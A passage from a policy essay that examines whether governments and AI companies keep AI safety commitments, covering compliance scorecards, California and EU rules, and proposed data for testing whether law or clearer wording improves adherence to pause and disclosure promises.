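| Create a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue | UN, 2024 | First report and first meeting in July 2026 |

Even the failure on thresholds is hard to call a broken promise, because the UK government described the agreement as an "ambition of developing proposals" for discussion, which arguably promised only discussion. The scientific report recorded in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* was a more concrete result, perhaps because one host could organise it and no government had to change its laws. The Council of Europe's treaty would require more of governments, and so far only the EU has ratified it.

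The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto regularly checks whether G7 members keep selected summit commitments. It gives a member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and -1 for none, which makes it easy to compare members. The scores are less useful for judging safety, because a member could earn +1 by sending officials to a meeting after promising to "advance discussions", but 0 if it had only half finished a difficult law it promised to pass. In the Hiroshima code, the G7 also asked companies to do nearly all the work, so governments made few commitments of their own.

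### What compliance does and doesn't prove

Wang and colleagues blame much of the poor compliance on how governments write commitments. They recommend stating exactly what would count as success, tailoring commitments to what each company does, and requiring companies to publish evidence. Turning commitments into law, with fines for breaking them, would not help much if companies don't know what they have promised.

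A badly designed law may weaken companies' promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own safety framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. This gives developers a reason to promise as little as the law allows. Legislators can avoid this by setting minimum contents for the frameworks, as the EU does in its code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Mistral has signed, so officials may eventually see its framework, which is still unavailable to the public.

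There are signs that law works better than voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. But their models were also becoming more dangerous, which might be why the companies revised the documents. The institute's reviewers still found too few measurable thresholds and independent audits in the frameworks.

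A high compliance score can also be misleading. Suppose a company makes ten promises, nine to publish documents and one to withhold any model that helps people make pathogens. It publishes the documents but then releases such a model. A scorecard that counts every promise equally would give it 90%, even though it broke the most important one. A company may also promise something it was going to do anyway, so OpenAI's 83% on the White House commitments does not show how much the company changed because of them.

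The pause promises are the best evidence against relying on clearer wording alone. Anthropic's old promise was fairly clear, but the company still dropped it because of competition. On disclosure, though, governments have not yet tried very hard to write precise requests with deadlines and a named person to check the result.

### What data would decide it

Researchers could sort promises by how clear they are and how much they cost to keep, then compare compliance across the groups:

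| | Cheap to keep | Costly to keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | Publish a framework by a set date | Withhold a model that fails a named test |
| **Vague** | Support safety research | Limit risks "as appropriate" |

If companies kept clear promises much more often than vague ones, even when that meant giving up a launch, governments would mainly need better drafting. They would need to pass laws if companies kept only the promises that required little sacrifice, however clear the wording. The researchers should estimate how much each promise requires a company to give up before looking at the results, or they may be tempted to conclude that every kept promise was easy to keep.

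Comparing the same developers' practices before and after a legal duty takes effect, alongside developers it does not cover, could show whether law itself changes behaviour. The comparison should include security tests and response times as well as documents. The OECD could contribute sooner by checking how many companies from the first round of reporting filed again and whether their answers improved. Its next review will use reports received by 1 September 2026, the date given in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

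The most useful missing number is how often developers reach a point where they ought to stop. Each developer could give its national authority a confidential record of every model that approached a threshold, with the test results, the decision and the reasons. Suppose the authorities then found that developers had held back five models, all of them reported in the news. If only six models had crossed a threshold, voluntary restraint would look fairly reliable, although the sixth case would need investigating. If 60 had, the five pauses would be exceptions.
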